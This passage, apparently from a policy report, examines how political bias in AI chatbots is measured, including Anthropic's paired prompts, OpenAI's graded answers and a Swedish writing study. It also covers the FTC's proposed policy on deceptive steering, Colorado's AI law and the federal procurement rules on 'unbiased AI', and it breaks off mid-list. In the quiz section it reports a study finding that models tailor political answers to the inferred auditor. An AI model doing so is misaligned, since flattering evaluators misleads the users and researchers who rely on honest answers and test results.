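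Stray describes his measure as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but the two can give opposite results when the evidence favours one side, because his measure consists of public opinion, which Wikipedia ignores. If many people who think vaccines cause autism would call an answer fair only if it treated their claim as an open question, seeking equal approval would push the model toward false balance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* stresses that a definition of neutrality has to deal with unresolvable differences in values as well as disputes about facts. The measure suits differences in values better. For example, it would work well for the question of whether higher pay justifies some job losses, but less well for the question of how many jobs would be lost.

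Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Two sides are probably enough for a yes-or-no question, but the Dutch test of voting advice showed that two are not enough for an election with many parties.

### Preference and evidence

David Rozado, a computer scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, centre their definition on evidence. Their proposal on the funding website Manifund, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, separates two qualities of a model. Viewpoint preference is its tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity is how well it handles evidence, which includes testing claims impartially, recalling facts, describing other people's views accurately and making well-calibrated forecasts.

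They combine the two in a formula:

ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

Suppose a model's preference for one side is 0.6. If its integrity is 0.9, its bias is 0.06, because its preference mostly follows the evidence. If its integrity is 0.2, its bias is 0.48.

The formula has two awkward results. First, a model with no preference scores zero for bias however badly it handles evidence, so one that gave equal space to true and false claims about vaccines could pass. Rozado and Tetlock accept this as part of their definition, and it is a good reason to report both scores, as they propose, and not just the product. Second, a model with perfect integrity also scores zero, however strongly it favours a higher minimum wage, even if its preference rests on a moral judgment that no evidence could settle.

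The proposal's main test, the turnabout test, gives a model the same material twice and changes only the political cues. For example, the model might grade a mathematical proof twice, with the proof attributed once to someone on the left and once to someone on the right. In a 2026 update to the proposal, Rozado reported results for thirty models. When only the person's politics changed, the models favoured the left slightly on average, and more capable models did so less. When the political cue was in the material itself, such as the source of a news article or which side a policy's results helped, the lean to the left was larger and did not shrink with capability. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant political cues helped only partly.

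### Quizzes

Many earlier studies gave models a political quiz, asking them to agree or disagree with a list of statements and then plotting their positions as if they were voters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3 percent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. But the paper argues that the result depends on the test used, and that models that look progressive on abstract questions look centrist on concrete policy decisions.

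A quiz's results also depend on where its designers set the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as they did with no instruction, although the quiz placed those answers on the libertarian left. This means that either the models' answers misrepresent centrist views or the quiz's centre is in the wrong place.

Models also adapt to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to three standard questionnaires, varying only how the person asking described themselves. The answers changed too much for each model to have one fixed ideology. A questionnaire score may therefore partly reflect answers tailored to a researcher's presumed preferences.

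### Anthropic's paired prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic both use open-ended requests instead of quizzes. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing positions, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The model being tested answers both prompts, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers together. The even-handedness score is based on whether the answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The grader also checks whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model being tested refused either request.

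In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four very small. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it says system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so scores from the two groups are not fully comparable.

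Scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 percent of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Anthropic originally reported 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure eleven days after publication. A model can therefore score well for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable if the prompts were requests for persuasive essays, as many were, but each user sees only one of the two essays.

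Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. High agreement shows that the graders apply the criteria consistently, though both could still miss the same problems. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

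Commercial models scored much lower when Phan and colleagues compared the rhetoric of paired answers. The stricter criteria probably explain most of the difference, though those models were somewhat newer. Anthropic had acknowledged that the more qualities a test compares, the fewer models will pass, and chose what it called a happy medium.

### OpenAI's graded answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

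A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced more bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

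OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. OpenAI did not give the share of political answers that were biased, which readers would need to judge how ChatGPT handles politics.

*Polistemics* (2026) proposes a way to make such grading easier to check. Its graders answer only yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it praises a party's position, softens the party's rhetoric or presents the party's views as facts. A separate step turns the answers into scores, so someone who disagrees about what is fair can change the scoring without regrading the text. The method also penalises false certainty, when a model claims more than its sources support, and false uncertainty, when it hedges although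 the evidence is clear. Tests that only count the sides in an answer would miss false uncertainty and might reward it.

### Human ratings and the *Washington Post*'s test

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, Andrew Hall of Stanford and a co-author asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether AI answers to political questions seemed slanted. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a lean to the left in some of the most popular models. People preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. Ratings like these are the closest existing evidence to what Stray's definition requires, but they measure only the slant that people notice. Most participants in the experiment with a slanted writing assistant did not notice its bias.

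In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put questions from that study to newer models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

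*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reran the test on two of the models and got results similar to the *Post*'s with the same instructions. The author then removed the word limit, then the rest of the instructions, and finally the questions on which one of the positions had little support even in the party it was supposed to represent. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

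| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

It is hard to be fair to both sides in 30 words, but removing the other instructions also had a large effect, even though none of them mentioned politics. One told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, but the follow-up experiments were too small to settle this.

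The rerun doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When two other models graded the answers more strictly, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers counted as balanced on the *Post*'s measure because they mentioned right-leaning arguments, but they gave the left-leaning ones more weight.

The *Post*'s measure can also reward false balance, because it favours answers that give both sides. Gemini gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, which counts in its favour on this measure. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Removing fringe questions avoids the problem, but the line between fringe and mainstream then depends on opinion polls, so a view could enter or leave the test if a party's voters changed their minds.

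### Writing tasks in Sweden

People often ask chatbots to write something rather than to state an opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such requests before Sweden's election in September. The study combined each of 107 political proposals, most from popular Swedish voting-advice websites, with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models wrote 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable.

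Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six groups: entirely for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, entirely against, and refusals. The researchers gave the first five groups values from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each model and proposal. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, for an average of −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

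With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's were entirely supportive on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38, and no model mostly opposed any proposal. This support does not necessarily reflect a political leaning, because the proposals pointed in different political directions and some of the "neutral" prompts asked for a case in favour. One example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which a helpful model would presumably write whatever its leanings.

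The researchers also compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. The method partly explains this. The parties' positions ran from −2 to +2 but could not be zero, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be at least one point from every party on every proposal. Its nearest party would be whichever had the mildest positions, even though its texts favoured no party.

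A Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), names Grok as the exception. That is fair on individual proposals, since Grok gave much more support than the other chatbots to deporting people for minor offences and banning burqas in public. But averaged over all the proposals, Grok was also in the middle, about equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, because its conservative positions on some subjects and different positions on others partly cancelled out.

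Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to grade by hand but have not finished checking the model's grading against it. Until they do, the large differences between Grok and the other models are more reliable than the small differences in distance from the parties.

### What the answers can't reveal

Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, linked Grok's results to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his views. This explanation is plausible, and the Grok incidents of 2025 show that instructions can change the politics of its answers, but the texts can't confirm it. The study warns that such patterns can have several causes. To tell them apart, an outsider would need the company's records, or at least access to the model at different stages of training.

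Tests like these also provide little evidence about AI search. OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and choose the sources. Even a test that included search would not show which pages a model had fetched but not used.

Most of these tests also use single requests, with no history of earlier conversations. The *Post* turned personalisation off, Anthropic graded one reply to one short prompt, and the Swedish researchers plan to study continuing conversations later. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that this limitation matters, because months of conversation give a chatbot many more clues to a person's politics than a questionnaire does.

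A test can't detect an omission that its designers also made. If the reference answer on the minimum wage covers only the cases for and against an increase, a model that does the same will score well, and nobody will notice that both left out the people who would rather top up low pay through the tax system.

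## Truthfulness of a company's claim to be neutral

When a company publishes test scores like these or tells customers that its chatbot is fair, it takes on a duty to be truthful that doesn't depend on any definition of balance. In the United States this duty comes mainly from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and from similar state laws. Regulators have mostly enforced it against fairly specific claims. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader version, under which a company could break the law by steering its model's answers even if it had never used the word "neutral".

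### The deception test

The FTC still works from a policy statement on deception that it issued in 1983. It treats a company's conduct as deceptive if:

- the company made a representation, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers
- consumers would be misled even when acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do

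The FTC doesn't have to find a consumer who was misled by the claim, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The company's motive doesn't matter either. Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that a company can't excuse a misleading claim by showing that it wanted to protect its reputation or comply with another law.

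A claim can be express or implied. If an implied meaning is clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC may rely on its own reading. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took from it. The FTC presumes that express claims and implied claims about health, safety or how well a product works are material, but it has promised special caution with other implied claims. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an untested claim can break the law even if nobody proves it false.

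None of this applies to puffery, boasts so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take them as fact. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "grown without pesticides" is not.

*Prager University v. Google* (2020) shows how much this exception can cover. PragerU, a producer of conservative educational videos, objected that YouTube had hidden dozens of its videos from people who turned on Restricted Mode, a filter for mature content. Its free-speech claim failed because YouTube is a private company. PragerU also accused YouTube of false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that businesses use to sue over misleading advertisements. It pointed to YouTube's statements that everyone deserves a voice and that people should be able to speak freely. The Ninth Circuit held that these were opinions or puffery. It added that YouTube's moderation policies weren't advertising,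 because YouTube had published them to explain how the service worked.

That second point would help a company less against the FTC, because Section 5 isn't limited to advertising, but the first would help just as much. Google's statement that political leanings do not influence its search rankings is easier to challenge than YouTube's praise of free speech, because it describes what a system does, and an investigator with access to that system could show that it is false.

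### Paid search results

A company can also mislead people by leaving something out. In 2001 a consumer group, Commercial Alert, complained to the FTC that search engines were selling places in their results without telling users. FTC staff decided against formal action, but in June 2002 they wrote to search companies advising them to separate paid results clearly from the rest and to explain "paid inclusion", in which a website pays to get into the index.

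By 2013 the labels had become harder to see, with some search engines marking advertisements with background shading so pale that many users would miss it. FTC staff wrote again, this time to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and 17 that specialised in shopping, travel or local business. They recommended stronger shading or borders and a plainly worded label close to the advertisement. They also said that a voice assistant reading out paid results should disclose the payment aloud.

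The letters are non-binding staff guidance, but their reasoning also applies to AI answers. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, not payment, so an unlabelled paid result misleads them even if the company hasn't lied. If an employers' association paid a chatbot company to use the association's estimate of job losses in answers about the minimum wage, and the company didn't disclose the payment, those answers would probably be deceptive for the same reason. A clear label would be harder to design, though, because the paid material might be half a sentence in the middle of a paragraph.

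### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face-recognition software for home security systems and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC accused it of having no evidence for this. According to the complaint, tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology showed that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them.

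IntelliVision settled, and the FTC's order became final in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires competent testing before the company makes any claims about that performance.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, agreed with the result but wrote separately about the word "bias". He pointed out that unequal error rates are only one of its several meanings. Because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, he argued, it needed evidence for every meaning that consumers might reasonably have understood.

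This approach would be demanding for a company that called its chatbot politically unbiased. Testers can at least count a face-recognition system's mistakes, because each photograph shows a particular person, but they have no similar set of correct answers to political questions. A customer might also take "unbiased" to mean that the chatbot gives both sides, follows the evidence or has no instructions to favour a party.

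### Missouri's question about the presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, invoked his state's consumer protection law over opinions given by chatbots. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Donald Trump last. Bailey called the rankings deceptive, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, among other things. In letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, he demanded internal records on how they might have suppressed or altered material to produce such answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, was reportedly the only one that declined to answer.

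This was a weak deception case. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism depends on how much weight to give diplomacy, rhetoric and domestic policy, so it is an opinion for much the same reason that the judge in *Search King* thought a PageRank was. Bailey would have needed to show that the rankings contradicted a claim the companies had made, such as a promise that their chatbots never rank politicians. The letters could still have an effect without a lawsuit, because answering a demand for internal records costs money and companies can easily have their chatbots decline to rank presidents.

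### The FTC's proposal

In its proposal, the FTC tries to supply the claim that Bailey's letters lacked. Donald Trump ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The resulting *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it, and Ferguson said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026).

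On 31 August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date, and it does not appear to have become final since. Even a final version would only explain to companies how the FTC reads the existing law. The agency would still have to bring a case and persuade a court before it could penalise anyone.

#### What companies say and what users expect

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public in their marketing, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including that Anthropic advertises Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure" and that xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes that users therefore reasonably expect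 truthful answers and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim. It adds that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI output without checking it further, a figure it takes from a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research.

Sayyed thinks much of this marketing is puffery. The FTC's list also includes "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", and he objects to turning such taglines into binding guarantees. He also objects to deriving one promise for the whole industry from different companies' advertisements, since the 1983 test applies to what each company said. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and argue that the quotations undermine the FTC's case, because "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises that customers can choose between.

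The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't measure what they believe about how companies train models, and the FTC cites no survey that does. As Sayyed observes, someone who never checks an answer may still expect the company to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC can more easily argue that a hidden agenda would matter to people. Sayyed accepts that consumers might well care whether a system is designed to answer their question or to advance someone else's aims, though he wants the FTC to prove it in each case.

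The search-advertising letters are the best precedent for the FTC here, because they also relied on an expectation that companies had not stated. But a company can look up payments in its accounts, whereas whether an instruction is "ideological" is often part of the political dispute itself.

#### What counts as steering

According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, the FTC considers a company likely to deceive if it steers output "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without an adequate disclaimer. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* gives the main example, a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". A company might also steer output to calm public criticism, advance its own policy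 views or avoid liability under a state law.

The most common objection is that every model is steered. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that developers make a model more accurate by intervening in it, so accuracy is a result of steering, not its starting point. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. The FTC's test requires a "worse output", and no investigator could establish which list was worse.

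The FTC partly answers this problem by comparing a system with what its users expect, rather than with an earlier, untouched version of the model. It also accepts that systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. The lack of an unsteered model therefore doesn't defeat the theory, but the FTC still needs a way to tell acceptable objectives from deceptive ones. It concedes in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

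ZwillGen's example of flattery shows how difficult it is to judge whether a company's claim to be neutral is true. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and developers often train them not to. If a user asks a chatbot to confirm that minimum-wage rises always destroy jobs and it gives evidence on both sides, the developer has overridden the request but has probably made the answer more accurate.

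Some critics also reject the FTC's assumption that correcting for bias reduces accuracy. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, says more than a decade of work on AI systems contradicts that assumption. ZwillGen gives face recognition as the standard example, since early systems worked well for white men and badly for many others until developers broadened the training data. The IntelliVision case fits this account. But the critics' point doesn't hold in every case. If a lender's model predicted defaults correctly and the lender then adjusted the scores to even out approval rates between groups, the scores could become less accurate, even if there were good social reasons for the change.

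Sayyed also notes that the FTC's examples all concern aims associated with the left, such as "equity", while it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. He argues that undisclosed safety refusals also steer users away from what they wanted, so the FTC should either apply the rule to both kinds of steering or show that consumers expect one but not the other. He doesn't call the exemptions bad policy. He adds that the FTC's only evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a Fox News report of an Anthropic employee's remarks, and suggests that the agency first use its power to order companies to hand over information.

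Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say Grok was a better example. They list several episodes in which its output seemed to follow instructions that users wouldn't have expected, and say the FTC never investigated xAI. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump would fit the FTC's theory closely, because xAI was advertising Grok as a seeker of truth.

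#### Why ordinary errors are excluded

The FTC excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, from its theory. The theory applies when a company designs a system to pursue a different goal from the one it advertises, whereas a hallucination is a failure to reach the advertised goal. Sayyed supports this distinction and would extend it to protect ordinary safety training.

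ZwillGen objects that hallucinations also depend on design choices, which makes the distinction less clear. Developers set the level of confidence a model must reach to give an answer instead of responding "I don't know". Lowering that threshold produces more answers, including more fabricated ones. The distinction probably works for extreme cases, such as an instruction to hide criticism of a politician, and less well for a company that accepts more errors to make its product seem smarter.

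The exclusion also means the proposal would miss much of the slant in AI answers. If a model picked up a lean from its training text without anyone at the company choosing it, the company hasn't steered anything. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank FDD, calls the proposal an important step but wants it to cover this gap. FDD would treat undisclosed influence by hostile governments as a material omission and have chatbots tell users when an answer relies heavily on such a government's media. It argues that this label wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the foreign material was true, and compares it to the FTC's rule that people who endorse products must reveal hidden connections to the seller.

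FDD's idea is more neutral than the FTC's because it concerns the source of information and not the view it supports. It would suit retrieved pages, whose source the company knows, but would work badly for training text. Waight and colleagues found, in the study that FDD cites, that most copies of Chinese state-coordinated text are not on known government or news sites. A company therefore often couldn't tell that a text needed a label.

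#### What disclosure would cure

A company could keep its system's design and avoid liability by disclosing the design to users. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure couldn't be in the terms of service and would have to dispel the idea that the system aims for the most accurate answer. The more the disclosure contradicted users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent it would have to be.

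This follows settled law on advertising, and Sayyed does not dispute it. The difficulty is what the notice would contain. American courts generally let the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC instead wants companies to announce that they have put an ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer who had trained a model to avoid racial stereotypes would presumably dispute that description.

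They suggest disclosing system prompts instead. A company could publish the existing text without having to characterise its own motives. In a 2026 study, 89 percent of participants supported some degree of disclosure. Publishing the prompt would have revealed the February instruction to Grok at once. But it wouldn't show what raters rewarded in post-training or what the model learned from its training text, so a model could be slanted even if its published prompt isn't.

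In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any mandate is necessary. It compares chatbots to video games, whose reviewers warn buyers about a game's politics, and notes that researchers already publish tests of bias in models. Such outside scrutiny works better for a bias that tests detect than for a narrow instruction that nobody has thought to test for.

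#### Free speech and vagueness

Groups as different as the ACLU (2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, raised First Amendment objections. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, wrote that the FTC had not explained how the First Amendment could allow it to act against such steering, even if the agency could prove that companies did it.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency announces that newspapers have implied that they aim at the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection. The three groups also doubt that officials would judge accuracy reliably. The World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses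 and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now tells Americans that this conclusion is not evidence-based. If the FTC relied on that agency, it could treat a correct answer about vaccines as steering.

The argument for the FTC is that the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims, and that deception law punishes the mismatch between a claim and a product, not the product's opinions. A newspaper that advertised "no owner has ever changed a story" would have a weak defence if its owner rewrote the front page every night. Sayyed accepts this reasoning for specific claims that can be proved false. The reasoning gets weaker as the FTC relies less on what a company said and more on what the agency assumes users believe. In the extreme case, the FTC would decide which answers are slanted and make companies correct them or admit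 the slant, which is close to the rebalancing of speech that the Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*.

Vagueness makes the problem worse because a company that can't tell which aims the FTC will call ideological may change its model to be safe, and no court would review the change. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to facts that an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data that the company said it would not use. This would exclude most complaints about tone or balance but still cover a secret instruction to ignore critical sources if the company had promised a full search.

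### Colorado's AI law

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides some state laws. If a state made a company change its model's output and the company didn't disclose the change, the company would be deceiving its customers, and in the FTC's view a state can't require that. The agency cites Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

According to PPC Land, xAI challenged the original version in court in April 2026, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side, and a judge temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing it. In May, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

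Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe the new law as covering automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the systems must notify the people affected. The law excludes AI systems not intended for such uses, so it would normally not cover a general chatbot's answer to a political question, such as one about the minimum wage.

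A state law conflicts with federal law, and is overridden, if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Sayyed argues that the FTC's own remedy shows there is no conflict, since a company could adjust its system for Colorado and tell its customers so. EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company is more likely to deceive people by breaking a state AI law than by obeying it, and notes that Congress has tried and failed to block such laws.

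A policy statement is also poorly suited to the purpose. The Federal Communications Commission issued a statement of internet principles in 2005 and later enforced them against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no power that Congress hasn't granted. The FTC's supporters on this issue mostly share its aim but not its legal theory. The R Street Institute agrees that fifty sets of state rules would burden AI companies, and the Cato Institute agrees that laws like Colorado's restrict speech. But R Street wants Congress to set a national framework and rejects Section 5 as a tool for policing algorithms' output.

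### The minimum-wage answer under three slogans

If the company behind the minimum-wage answer, which gave a careful estimate for only one side, faced a complaint under the ordinary deception test, the outcome would depend more on the company's advertisement than on the answer.

If the company had called its chatbot "helpful", the complaint would almost certainly fail. Nobody can measure whether the answer was helpful in general, and a user might have found it useful despite the imbalance. The FTC's proposal would change this outcome only if the agency could show that the company had deliberately steered the answer and that users expected it not to. A hidden payment from the employers' association would be deceptive however the company described its chatbot.

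"Objective" is harder to assess. In an advertisement that also promised "brilliant" and "inspiring" answers, a court might well treat it as puffery, as in *Prager*. On a page about how the chatbot handles politics, users could take it to mean that the company gives the model no political instructions, that the model doesn't express opinions, or that its answers reflect the evidence fairly. By Ferguson's reasoning in IntelliVision, the company would need support for each reasonable meaning. A system prompt telling the model to stress job losses would contradict all three, while a slant from the training text would contradict only the last. One lopsided answer wouldn't be enough to prove such a slant, since the next user might get a better one.

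A company that advertises its model as "politically even-handed by our tests" makes claims that an investigator can check. The company must have run tests, the tests must have measured something that users would recognise as even-handedness, and the model on sale must have passed. The FTC requires advertisers who cite tests to have the kind of evidence they describe. The company might not meet that requirement if it tested an older model, left out the system prompt that customers get, or tested without web search and then advertised an AI search product. Even an accurate score could mislead people. Anthropic's results showed that a model can do well on paired prompts by writing two equally one-sided essays, but a customer might take the slogan to mean that each answer is balanced.

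Even so, the lopsided answer might not make the slogan false, because a model that passes 94 percent of its tests still fails some. The company would have a good defence if it had published its method and results and stated their limits. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider existing benchmarks too flawed for the government to require, but useful as evidence for claims that companies choose to make. ZwillGen likewise recommends asking whether a company can back up what it says.

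That approach avoids most of the free-speech problem, but it encourages companies to make vague claims. A company that tests its chatbot carefully and publishes the score gives investigators a specific claim to disprove, while a competitor that does no testing can call its product "helpful" at almost no risk.

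## Political neutrality as a condition of US government purchases

The US government writes its own definition of neutrality into contracts for the language models it buys. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and in December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told agencies how to apply it. The order covers only government purchases because it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. The FTC's later proposal is not limited to government purchases.

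### The order's two principles

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, lets agencies buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

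The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also requires developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order's phrase "intentionally encode" would cover a system prompt that told the model to defend one party's tax plan, or post-training that rewarded such answers. It would not cover a political lean that the model picked up from its training text without anyone at the company intending it. The order doesn't define "ideological" or settle what happens if a company finds a lean in its own tests and sells the model anyway.

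The two exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop hidden slant. A speechwriter at the Agriculture Department who asks for the best case for farm subsidies has chosen a one-sided answer, and a user who can see that a developer has built in a judgment can allow for it. The order accordingly directed OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. But those documents go to the agency, and a system prompt in a procurement file is hardly "readily accessible" to the end user, as the exemption requires.

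The truth-seeking principle doesn't mention intent, so an accidental slant could breach it by making a factual answer false.

### What vendors must hand over

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB's memorandum M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, they must ask a vendor for:

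- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Developers already publish some of the information on the minimum list. The list doesn't include the system prompt, so an agency that asked only for the listed items might never see an instruction like the one that told Grok to ignore criticism of Elon Musk and Trump.

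An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for "enhanced" disclosure:

- system prompts, and anything done in training that affects factual accuracy
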